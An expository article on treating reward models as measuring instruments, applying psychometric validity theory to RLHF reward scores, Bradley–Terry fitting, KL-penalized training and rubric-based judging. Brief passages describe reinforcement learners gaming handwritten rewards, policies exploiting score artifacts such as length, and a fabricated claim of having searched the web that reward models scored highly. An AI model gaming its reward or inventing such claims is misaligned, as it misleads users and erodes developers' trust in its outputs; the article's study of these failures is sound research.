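# Reward Models as Measuring Instruments: Validating Scores for Helpfulness and Harmlessness

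## Reward models, and what it means for a score to measure something

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward score. Developers usually train it on human judgements about which of two responses is better. They use the scores to choose among responses, or to train a chatbot's language model to produce responses that score higher. People who use these scores often take a higher number to mean a more helpful answer, or a less harmful one. Whether this interpretation is justified is a question about measurement, and psychologists and test designers have long had methods for answering such questions about exams, questionnaires and ratings.

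In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models from human feedback, Lambert presents two poems about an optimistic goldfish that two commercial chatbots wrote in February 2025 in response to the same request. One is in tidy rhymed couplets and ends with an ocean growing in the fish's heart. The other is looser and has a joke about a three-second memory. Lambert reports no reward scores for them, so suppose, for illustration, that a reward model gives the rhymed poem 2.1 and the looser one 1.3.

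The gap of 0.8 may mean that the rhymed poem is better. It may mean only that most of the people who labelled the training data would have picked it, perhaps because they were in a hurry or liked rhyme. Or the score may track neat formatting, which happened to correlate with winning responses in the training data. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the statistical rule behind most reward models, a gap of 0.8 means a 69 percent chance that a labeller prefers the rhymed poem, but that prediction would also need to be checked. When a task has a checkable result, such as a sum or a program that must pass tests, developers can reward correctness directly. Nobody can look up which poem is better, and Lambert explains that preferences are for cases like this, where no right answer exists.

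### From human comparisons to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes to get more reward. Traditionally a designer wrote the rule that set the reward, which is hard to do well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the handwritten rule with people's judgements.

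To collect training data for a reward model, a developer assembles prompts, has a language model write two or more responses to each, and asks people which response they prefer. Comparing responses is much easier than writing them. A labeller who could not write a good poem about a goldfish can still say which of two is better.

Next the developer fits the reward model, which is usually a language model altered to output a number instead of text. Fitting adjusts the model's weights until the responses that labellers preferred tend to get higher scores. The model receives only the text and a record of which response won, with no definition of helpfulness, so anything that helped a response win can end up in the score. Lambert lists honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the things compressed into this one number, along with the labeller's culture and the interface the labeller used.

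In the last step, the developer optimizes the language model, called the policy, against the reward model. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Unchecked, this process can lead the policy to write strange text that scores well but reads badly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. To compute it, they divide the probability the policy now gives a response by the probability the starting model gave it, take the natural logarithm, and average the result over responses the policy writes. If the starting model would have written a response one time in a thousand and the policy now writes it one time in a hundred, the ratio is ten and its logarithm is about 2.3.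 With a penalty weight of 0.1, the penalty lowers that response's score by 0.23.

The weight matters a good deal. At 0.1, a policy trained to the optimum of this trade-off would multiply the odds of the rhymed goldfish poem over the looser one by about 3,000 because of the gap of 0.8 alone, turning a mild preference among labellers into something close to a rule. The scores are invented, and real training runs usually stop well short of the optimum, but the example shows why someone might care what a gap of 0.8 means.

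The simplest form of optimization is best-of-n sampling, which does not change the policy's weights. A developer samples n responses to a prompt, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. If the scores for a prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 4 is on average about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 about 1.8, and the best of 100 about 2.5. The gains shrink as n grows, but each increase in n selects more strongly for whatever raises the score, whether or not the developer meant to reward it.

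A developer can also skip the reward model and train a policy directly on the comparisons. Kaufmann and colleagues note that this approach saw little use for a long time but has recently attracted new interest, especially for language models. One advantage they see in training the reward model and the policy separately is that developers can evaluate the reward model in isolation. Every method of validating a reward model as an instrument requires this, because developers have to keep the model fixed while they test it.

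### Construct, operationalization, reliability, validity

A teacher gives a reading test to find out how well each ten-year-old in a class understands written text. Understanding is a construct, a property that a score should reflect but that has to be inferred because nobody can observe it directly. The operationalization is the procedure that produces the score, here the passages, questions, answer key and time limit. The measurement model is the set of assumptions that link the construct to the operationalization, for instance that a child who understands more will answer more questions correctly.

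In the simplest measurement model, an observed score equals the true value plus an error. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, write this for a person's height as ĥ = h + ε. The average of many measurements approaches the true height only if the errors scatter evenly around zero. Jacobs and Wallach cite a finding that both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, and that men do it more often and by more. Averaging ten thousand such reports would give a very precise estimate that is too high. A reward model that consistently scores long answers too high has the same problem, and scoring more answers will not fix it.

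Reliability is the extent to which a score stays the same when someone repeats the measurement under equivalent conditions. If a child gets 80 on a test and 45 on an equivalent test a week later, having neither learned nor forgotten anything, the test is unreliable. Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with over 26 years' experience who received 6 out of 100 from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness, and 96 the next year. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, defines three kinds of reliability: agreement among several indicators of the same thing, stability over time, and consistency across differently worded versions that mean the same. Stability over time is easy for a reward model to achieve, because the same model ordinarily returns the same number when run twice on the same text, but consistency across rewordings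 is harder.

Validity concerns whether a score supports the interpretation people give it. A reading test that secretly recorded how fast each child writes might be very reliable without measuring comprehension. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, names two general threats to validity. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow, as when every passage is an adventure story. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where something outside the construct affects the scores. Messick gives the example of a passage that some pupils already know well, which makes their scores too high as a measure of comprehension. He adds that people can reasonably dispute what counts as irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but may be part of what a test of some broader mathematical ability should measure.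 People can similarly dispute whether length is irrelevant when scoring a chatbot's answer.

### Three accounts of validity

Test designers once validated a test mainly by correlating it with a criterion, an outside standard such as later job performance. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) addressed cases where no criterion is good enough. It proposed using a nomological network, a set of predicted relations that connects the construct to observable things and to other constructs. A test measures the construct to the extent that its scores fit these predicted relations.

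Cronbach and Meehl worked through an imaginary "test X" whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That figure needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add that the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. The theory of anxiety is consistent with all of these results, and the near-zero correlations make the ambition explanation hard to defend. For a reward score interpreted as helpfulness, comparable predictions might be that people finish more tasks with higher-scoring answers, and that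 cutting the crucial step from a recipe lowers its score while padding the recipe does not raise it.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted an estimate of how far a test is valid, rather than a simple verdict that it is. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in its scores (0.40 squared) is unrelated to creativity. A developer could make the same calculation for reward scores and response length, but only after someone has decided whether length is part of helpfulness. Cronbach and Meehl also held that public validation is impossible unless the users of a construct accept much the same network of laws defining it. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "did what I asked" has a different network from someone who takes it to mean "left me better off".

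On this account, a score can also become more reliable than the judgements it came from. People first judged temperature by touch. Thermometers agreed with touch fairly well but gave more regular results, and they replaced it as the standard once physicists had a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands. In principle, a reward model could also become a better guide than its labellers, so a disagreement between them would not automatically count against the model. But physicists trusted thermometers because the readings fitted many other physical regularities, and there is no theory of helpfulness comparable to the theory of heat.

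Samuel Messick set out a wider view of validity in 1989 and restated it in 1995. He defines validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the ways people interpret and act on scores, not as a property of the test itself. Each use of a score therefore needs its own justification. A reading score might be sound evidence for placing a child in a reading group but poor evidence for rating the child's teacher. Messick counts the social consequences of testing as part of the evidence, but he treats only harm caused by a defect in the measurement as a problem for validation. He considers harm caused by an accurate score a problem of social policy.

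The testing profession's reference work, *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing (2014 Edition)* (2014), takes a similar view. The American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes it jointly with the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. Lin summarizes validity in the *Standards* as an argument, built on accumulated evidence, for a particular interpretation of scores. Sireci and Padilla list the five sources of that evidence: test content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and the consequences of testing.

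Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Concept of Validity* (2004) that validity theory had become too complicated. They defined a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. On this definition, correlations with other attributes are irrelevant to validity, and research should study how the attribute produces the score. The definition is hard to meet for helpfulness because the same explanation of a tax form may help a newcomer and bore an accountant. If helpfulness exists as an attribute, it probably belongs to a response together with a prompt and a reader, not to the text alone.

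The three accounts can disagree about the same reward model. A model might agree with labellers on 80 percent of new comparisons only because labellers tend to prefer longer answers and its score rises with length. Under Cronbach and Meehl's account, it meets the prediction about agreement with labellers but fails the one about padding. Under Messick's, it may be suitable for filtering out near-empty replies but not for ranking two full ones. Under the causal account, it does not measure helpfulness, even if it is a useful filter, because changes in length cause the changes in its score.

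Psychologists and philosophers have not settled this dispute, and it has carried over into AI evaluation. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that the Messick view avoids awkward commitments about whether constructs are real, but makes validity so broad that it is hard to tell where anyone has established it. It favors nomological networks, whereas *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* urges psychologists to move on from them. Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, side with the causal account and restrict validity to claims about measurement. *Position* (2025) applies that account to tests of AI systems but acknowledges that, in practice, showing that a hidden attribute causes a score remains hard scientific work. A reward model is easier to study in this way than a child, because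 an experimenter can edit a response at will and score it again.

### From testing to reward models

Jacobs and Wallach brought this vocabulary to machine learning through work on fairness. They argued that many harms from computational systems come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization, which computer scientists tend to treat as the same thing. In one case they discuss, American health systems identified the patients who most needed extra care with software that used past spending as a proxy for need. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, and in one such model only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black. A labeller's click is roughly the same kind of proxy for helpfulness, because it is related to helpfulness and easy to record but also depends on other things.

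Researchers have since extended the same ideas to automated judges, which are language models that grade other models' output. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to these judges. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) defines a judge's validity by how its verdicts respond to edits that change the correct verdict and to edits that don't. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) objects that researchers have treated different evaluators as interchangeable proxies for a single "success", even though an agent may complete a task while breaking the rules.

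Lin separates studies of a language model's own psychology from uses of the model as a tool, and allows that a tool for classifying text may need only accuracy and reliability. A reward model is such a tool, since it scores the helpfulness of a response rather than its own. But accuracy has to be judged against a criterion, and Cronbach and Meehl devised construct validity for situations in which no available criterion is adequate. For the goldfish poems, the only available criterion is the labellers' choice.

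The questions below, adapted from the five sources of evidence, lay out what a developer would have to show to justify reading a reward score as a measure of helpfulness.

| Source of evidence | Question about the reading test | Question about the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the passages and questions cover the kinds of reading that matter? | Do the prompts, responses and labelling instructions cover what "helpful" means in the intended use? |
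| Response processes | Do children answer by understanding the passage, or by spotting clues in the questions? | Did labellers apply the stated criteria, and does the score depend on what makes an answer helpful or on surface features? |
| Internal structure | Do the questions hang together as one skill, or as several? | Does one number suit the construct, or do accuracy, completeness and safety come apart? |
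| Relations to other variables | Do scores agree with other reading measures, and differ from measures of writing speed? | Do scores agree with expert ratings and users' success, and differ from measures of length or harmlessness? |
| Consequences | What happens to children and teaching once schools act on the scores? | What does the policy produce once developers select or train on the score, and who is worse off? |

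Strong evidence in one row does not make up for a gap in another. Accuracy on comparisons held back from training, often reported for reward models, is weaker evidence for the fourth row than it seems. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish predicting new cases of the same data from predictive validity, which means predicting relevant things that were not used to construct the score. Held-out labels from the same labellers, working under the same instructions, test only whether the score predicts new cases of the same data.

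## Deciding what the score is meant to measure, and for what use

A reward model that does well on held-out comparisons can predict which responses its labellers pick. Most people who use the score want to know something else. They could take the score to indicate at least four things: which response an annotator would pick, how satisfied a user would be, how good the response is, or how helpful or harmless it is.

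These often coincide, but they differ in an example from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Researchers at the AI company Anthropic wrote the example as a test item, in which someone asks for help understanding how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant apologizes for not knowing and suggests Google. In the other, it claims to have searched the web and fluently explains that there are 270 electors, of whom a candidate needs at least 250. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.) The researchers marked the apology as better, but their reward models scored the other response much higher.

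The score may have correctly predicted which response an annotator would pick. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check facts much, and found that the workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. The user might well be satisfied too, at least until someone corrected them. But the response is a bad account of the Electoral College. Its helpfulness relative to the apology is harder to judge, because Bai and colleagues themselves describe the apology as honest but unhelpful, yet it would mislead the user less than the wrong numbers. The two responses would probably get similar harmlessness scores.

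The evidence is strongest for reading the score as a prediction of annotators' preferences. On held-out comparisons, the gap between two scores predicted fairly accurately how often crowdworkers preferred the higher-scoring response. Bai and colleagues extend this result to users only if the crowdworkers represent those users well, and only for responses like the ones in the training data.

### What annotators worked from

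In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) propose that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. They describe a helpful assistant as one that makes a clear attempt at the task, does so concisely, asks for details it needs, and redirects ill-informed requests, such as how to build a website in assembly language. In an appendix they define helpfulness as always trying to do what is in people's best interests. These definitions can conflict. Someone who asks which cigarettes to buy would get a recommendation under the first, and perhaps advice on quitting under the second. Askell and colleagues leave open whether "interests" should mean preferences, idealized preferences or wellbeing.

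They describe a harmless assistant as one that is not offensive or discriminatory, politely refuses to aid dangerous acts, and takes care with consequential advice. They add that what counts as harmful varies with culture, who is asking, and the time and place. They point out that helpfulness and harmlessness become one criterion if harm is never in a person's interest and withholding a benefit always counts as harm. They kept the two apart because it is easier in practice to tell active harm from a withheld benefit.

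Annotators were told less than this. Askell and colleagues typically asked people to pick the more helpful and honest of two responses. Bai and colleagues explicitly declined to define the terms and mostly let crowdworkers interpret them. But for the helpfulness task, they told workers that the assistant should help as a friend or a subject expert would, and warned them not to reward invented facts. If a user asked the cost of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, they considered an exact price "a terrible response", since the assistant could not have known it. They considered it good for the assistant to admit that it can't search the internet, and better to add a rough estimate.

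For harmlessness, the researchers told workers to provoke the assistant into behaving badly and then choose the more harmful response. The preferred response in this data is therefore the one workers didn't choose, which could be a considerate refusal or a confused, useless reply. The helpfulness instructions also called for polite refusals of highly inappropriate requests, so the helpfulness labels partly reflect harmlessness.

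The crowdworkers had to decide for themselves how to trade accuracy against tone and what counts as harm. When Bai and colleagues first reviewed their workforce, roughly 20 people had produced about 80 percent of the data. The researchers chose whom to keep mainly by the quality and variety of their writing. The researchers' own judgments matched the crowdworkers' only about 63 percent of the time, though some of that gap may come from unstable preferences rather than different ideas of helpfulness.

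### Written rubrics

Some reward systems from 2025 and 2026 instead use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A judge, usually a language model, checks a response against the criteria, and the weighted total becomes the reward. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rubric for an email declining a meeting: two points for declining and proposing another time, two for a greeting and sign-off, and one for avoiding negative or insulting language. These criteria define "helpful" for this request, but an email that declined the wrong meeting could still get all five points.

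In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), the reward model writes some of the criteria. It is prompted to list weighted criteria specific to the request, then score the responses against them. The definition of a good response therefore changes from one request to the next, so an 8 for a poem may not mean the same thing as an 8 for a legal question.

Written criteria can still leave room for the annotator's discretion. Aich and colleagues give the example of a rubric that awards ten points if a summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed". A grader using it is about as free as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers were. But anyone can inspect a written rubric before using it.

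### Content evidence

Content evidence concerns the steps test makers take to ensure that the items reflect the construct, such as drawing up a blueprint of topics or having an expert panel review the questions (Cook and Hatala, 2016, *Validation of educational assessments*). For a reward model, the items are the prompts, the responses and the criteria. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers ask for help with any text-based task and relied on the resulting diversity. Their first dataset had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons, but a developer can't tell from that total whether medical questions, say, are well covered. The responses matter too. Bai and colleagues suspect that their reward models misjudged the election answer partly because a person wrote it, and they had trained the models only on text written by language models.

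Aich and colleagues automated a content validity check of 60 rubrics that human experts had written for two sets of AI agent tasks. For each task, the language model GPT-5.5 plays five experts, including a paramedic and a cardiologist for an audit of emergency cardiac care. Each expert votes on whether each criterion in the rubric is essential. If n of N experts vote yes, the criterion's content validity ratio is (n − N/2)/(N/2), so four votes out of five give 0.6 and two give −0.2.

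The simulated experts also propose objectives for the task, which the procedure merges into a weighted list. The experts rate every criterion against every objective from 0 to 3. A criterion with low ratings for every objective serves none of them. If the criteria that carry most of the points all serve the same objective, the rubric underrepresents the others.

High ratings might only mean that the judge tends to rate everything highly. Aich and colleagues therefore have it rate other criteria in the same way, including generic statements about quality and criteria from a related but wrong field. For the cardiac audit, these might be "the report is well organized" and a requirement about the timing of stroke scans. The rubric's own criteria must score clearly higher than these.

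A rubric can pass these checks and still weight its criteria badly. In one example from Aich and colleagues, the rubric for a memo on whether to freeze a project gives five points each for the filename, one reported figure and clear headings, but only one for the right recommendation. A memo with the wrong recommendation can still score 15 out of 16. They looked for this fault by correlating each rubric's weights with the experts' votes. The correlation was negative in 10 of the 48 rubrics for which they could compute it, meaning that criteria the panel thought less essential tended to carry more points.

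That finding relies on the panel's judgment. Human experts wrote the rubrics and a language model judged them, so a negative correlation could mean the model misjudged which criteria are essential. Aich and colleagues also planted eight kinds of fault in the rubrics. A simple classifier using their measures identified the right kind 75 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for a language model asked directly. This is good evidence that the measures detect planted faults, but weaker evidence that the panel is right about what is essential. The measures can also be gamed, since merging several criteria into one made a rubric look more relevant.

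### What people value and what they reward

Content evidence relies on what people say matters, which may differ from what they reward when they rate actual responses. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compared the two in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important attributes of AI responses, such as factuality and safety, were to them. They then held several conversations with AI models. Each conversation opened with up to four models answering the same message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 responses from 21 models and compares only answers to the same message from the same person.

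Length, which was not mentioned in the survey, had the largest association with ratings. A response one standard deviation longer was rated 5.56 points higher, with the other measured features and the model that wrote it held constant. Language typical of refusals was associated with ratings 2.14 points lower. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference (0.05 points), although participants had rated the importance of safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average.

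Chen and colleagues tested whether people who gave an attribute more priority also gave more weight to a text feature chosen to represent it. The average effect was 0.09 rating points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.25. People may still reward what they say they value, because some of the features may be poor measures. Caution phrases, for example, were nearly unrelated to how safe participants thought a response was. Chen and colleagues then added a measure of how strong on that attribute other participants had found the model that wrote the response. The average effect was 0.85 points for this measure and 0.00 for the text features. People who prioritized creativity, for instance, tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative.

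This second analysis was exploratory, and its measure applies to whole models rather than single responses. Models that seemed strong on one attribute tended to seem strong on the others, though a smaller effect of 0.29 remained after Chen and colleagues removed this general impression of quality. The results give some support to rubrics that name attributes people care about, but much less to rubrics that turn those attributes into countable features.

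They also make it likely that a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to favor length, even if its developers didn't intend it to. This need not be an error, since the median response in PRISM had only 57 words, and at that size a longer answer may contain more information. Asking people about length directly seems to help, since participants who requested shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings.

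### From a score to a decision

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, proposes that test designers first state the chain of inferences that leads from a performance to a decision, and then look for evidence for each inference. Suppose a city housing office is building an assistant for tenants. Housing advisers have compared 20,000 pairs of answers, and the office wants to read a higher score as "this answer leaves the tenant better able to solve the problem". Its chain would have four inferences.

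1. Scoring: the number reflects how well the answer deals with the question. The office could check that advisers followed the instructions, and that getting a notice period wrong lowers the score while a friendlier closing line doesn't raise it.
2. Generalization: the result would hold for other advisers and for other questions of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give sufficient conditions for this kind of inference. The test data must be independent of the model, drawn independently from one population, and large enough. If the office collected every question in July, it would have few about broken heating.
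3. Extrapolation: what advisers prefer on a screen matches what helps tenants. The office could follow up and see whether tenants who got higher-scoring answers sent the right letter before the deadline.
4. Use: acting on the score does more good than harm. The office would need to compare outcomes with and without the reward model, and check that no group of tenants ends up worse off.

Cook and Hatala advise testing the most doubtful assumptions first, which here probably means extrapolation. If the office has good evidence for the first two links and none for the third, it should follow Freiesleben and Zezulka's recommendation and narrow its claim to "this score predicts which answer housing advisers prefer". That narrower claim might be quite useful.

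Kane's approach has critics. *The interpretation-use argument* reports the complaint that the approach is too flexible to be practical. *Validity arguments for patient-reported outcomes* notes that Kane used five inferences for theoretical constructs, so four may be too few for helpfulness. In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek argues that supporting what a score means and supporting its use are separate concerns, and that calling both "validity" has slowed the field's progress. On his view, the fourth link needs its own defense.

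### Four uses

Messick's point that each use of a score needs its own justification applies in medicine too. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test, which is still useful for monitoring patients after prostate cancer treatment. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and often to treatment that doesn't help. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* applies Kane's chain to a checklist for preparing a surgical robot and finds enough evidence to use it to give trainees feedback, but not to accredit them. Developers use reward scores in at least four ways, and each adds something to the chain.

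To rank systems, a developer averages each system's scores over many prompts, and must also assume that the score's errors affect all the systems equally. If 100 words of padding raise a score by 0.2, a system that pads its answers by 150 words more than another gains a lead of 0.3 from padding alone, and adding more prompts won't remove it. On Bai and colleagues' scale, that lead is worth about 52 Elo points, the unit used to rate chess players, or a predicted win rate of 57 percent against an otherwise equal system.

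Filtering data means keeping only the responses that score above a cutoff. Small errors matter less if the aim is only to remove very bad responses. However, using a single cutoff requires scores to mean the same thing across prompts, but labellers usually compare responses to the same prompt. If the housing model gave lower scores to all answers about heating, a cutoff could remove the topic from the data.

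Best-of-n sampling compares responses to one prompt, so it avoids that problem. But it depends on the score being accurate for the best few candidates, where scores tend to be least reliable. Bai and colleagues, who mostly sampled 16 responses at a time, found that their reward models became less accurate when both responses in a pair had high scores.

Training a policy requires the most of the scores. Their order matters, and so does the size of the gaps between them, as it did for the two goldfish poems. The chain also has to hold for responses that didn't exist when the developer collected the evidence. Bai and colleagues trusted their scores within the range they had tested, but reported significant failures when training pushed the policy toward much higher scores.

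## How comparisons become a number, and what the number can mean

Labellers who compare the two goldfish poems pick a winner but don't assign scores such as 2.1 or 1.3. A statistical model turns many such choices into scores, and what the scores can mean depends on that model and on how much information the choices contain. A developer may read the scores in three ways, each needing more support than the one before: as an order (the rhymed poem is better), as intervals (this gap is twice as large as that one), or as absolute levels (2.1 stands for the same quality in a poem as in an explanation of a tax form).

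### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each response a score r. The chance that a labeller prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The gap between two scores is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds that a labeller picks the higher-scoring response. A gap of zero gives each response a 50 percent chance. A gap of 1.1 gives odds of e^1.1, or about 3 to 1, which is a 75 percent chance for the higher-scoring response. Doubling the gap to 2.2 squares the odds to about 9 to 1, or 90 percent.

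*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) assumes that every response has one true utility, and that each labeller adds a personal bias to it and picks whichever response comes out higher. The Bradley–Terry formula follows if the difference between a labeller's biases for the two responses has a standard logistic distribution. A normal distribution gives Thurstone's 1927 model, in which a gap of 1.1 means that the higher-scoring response is preferred 86 percent of the time. The spread of the labellers' biases thus sets the unit of the score, so a group that disagreed less would produce a larger gap for the same two poems.

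Test designers call the same formula the Rasch model. A pupil's ability and a question's difficulty take the place of the two responses' scores, so the chance that the pupil answers correctly is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty. A pupil whose ability exceeds the difficulty by 1.1 has a 75 percent chance of answering correctly.

To fit the scores, a developer looks for those that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. The loss for one comparison is then

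loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the standard loss for reward models. The loss is 0.29 when the preferred response scores 1.1 higher than the other, and 1.39 when it scores 1.1 lower. Suppose 100 labellers compare the same two responses and 75 choose A. The total loss is lowest when the model gives A a 75 percent chance of being chosen, which requires A to score 1.1 higher. With only one labeller, the loss keeps falling as the chosen response's lead grows, so that comparison alone can't determine how large the gap should be.

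Most reward-model data look like the second case. Sun and colleagues contrast them with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. It had compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, which is over 26,000 comparisons per model on average. A response in reward-model training usually appears in only one comparison, so the size of the gap between its score and the other response's score has to be inferred from labels on similar texts. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network with enough comparisons can recover the true rewards this way, up to an added constant. They assume that the labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that preferences vary smoothly with the network's representation of the text.

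### What the choices leave undetermined

Adding 10 to the scores of both goldfish poems leaves the gap at 0.8 and the prediction at 69 percent, so no comparison between the poems could reveal the change. The same is true of any amount added to the scores of every response to one prompt. If an explanation of a tax form scores 3.0, the poems can score below it at 2.1 and 1.3 or above it at 12.1 and 11.3, and the loss is the same. Score gaps can therefore be compared across prompts, but the scores themselves can't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a reward model "not an absolute measurement device".

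The Rasch model also leaves the zero point open, but there is only one for the whole test, because many pupils answer the same questions and this links everyone to one scale. Preference data normally have no links between prompts, because labellers compare only responses to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason for this restriction and suggest asking labellers to compare responses to different prompts. They argue that these labels would be more accurate, because the true gaps between responses would tend to be larger. But a labeller comparing a poem about a goldfish with an explanation of a tax form would have to mean the same thing by "better" as when comparing two poems. That seems doubtful for prompts so different, though it may work for two questions about tax.

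A trained network still gives each prompt some level, which can carry information even though the loss does not constrain it. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took 378 prompts with four responses each, all rated by people for helpfulness from 0 to 4. With each of six reward models, they selected the top-scoring 30 percent of the whole pool. The selected responses had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt, which preserves every ranking within a prompt but removes the prompt's level. Selecting by the adjusted scores lowered the average rating for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

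The two largest drops came from models trained only on pairwise preferences. Perhaps a network that learns to spot a confused answer to one prompt also gives low scores to confused answers to other prompts. The loss doesn't guarantee this, so a developer who wants to use a single cutoff has to check it for their own model.

Sometimes no set of scores fits the choices exactly. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 52 percent of the time, B to C 90 percent, and A to C 60 percent. Under Bradley–Terry, the score gap between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C, so the first two percentages imply that A should beat C about 91 percent of the time. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that scores can reproduce the percentages exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A to B to C and back to A. Developers fit the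 model even when this condition fails. If each pair appears equally often, the fitted scores rank responses by their total wins. In this example B ranks first, although a majority prefers A to each of the others.

Xing attributes such loops to attention. C's mistake might be obvious next to B but hard to notice next to A, where both answers are equally fluent. In Xing's model, the log-odds equal the true gap multiplied by the labeller's attention to it, plus a term for default tendencies such as liking a familiar format. Even without that last term, the labels determine only the product of gap and attention. A near-even split can mean that two responses are equally good or that one has a serious flaw few people noticed, and more labels of the same kind won't show which is true. Xing found loops in Chatbot Arena votes that were larger than sampling noise would produce. Those votes pool many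 people and prompts, which can also create loops, so the loops are stronger evidence against a single score per chatbot than for attention as the cause.

### Why the size of a gap matters

When a developer trains a policy π with a KL penalty of weight β, the quantity to maximize for each prompt is the policy's average score minus β times its KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. Rafailov and colleagues give the known solution:

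π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is a response and Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why this is the optimum, we solve the formula for the score, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the quantity to maximize gives β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so π = π* is the best choice.

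This formula gives the factor of about 3,000 for the goldfish poems, as e^(0.8/0.1). With β = 1 the factor would be 2.2, the same as the labellers' odds. If the correct gap were 0.4, the factor at β = 0.1 would be about 55. Both gaps rank the rhymed poem first, but they lead to very different policies.

The missing zero doesn't matter here, because adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt multiplies every term and Z by e^(10/β), which cancels. The unit hardly matters either, because doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β, which developers tune anyway. Unequal stretching is the main problem. If a score exaggerates gaps in formatting relative to gaps in accuracy, no choice of β corrects the distortion.

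Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only to preserve the order of the true rewards, because the best response then remains the best. Order is enough for best-of-n sampling, where the size of the lead doesn't matter, but not for the KL-penalized optimum or for choices under uncertainty. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) describes a system choosing between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually goes well but is occasionally catastrophic. Knowing that good beats mediocre and mediocre beats catastrophic doesn't settle the choice, because it also depends on how much worse the catastrophe is.

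### Pooling labellers who want different things

Suppose 60 percent of labellers prefer response A to response B by 1 unit of utility, and 40 percent prefer B by 5 units. B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units. But if every labeller picks their favourite, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model scores A higher by 0.41.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as which group a labeller belongs to. Its example is a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. The poorer students need that information badly, but every choice counts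 equally, so training on the pooled labels teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

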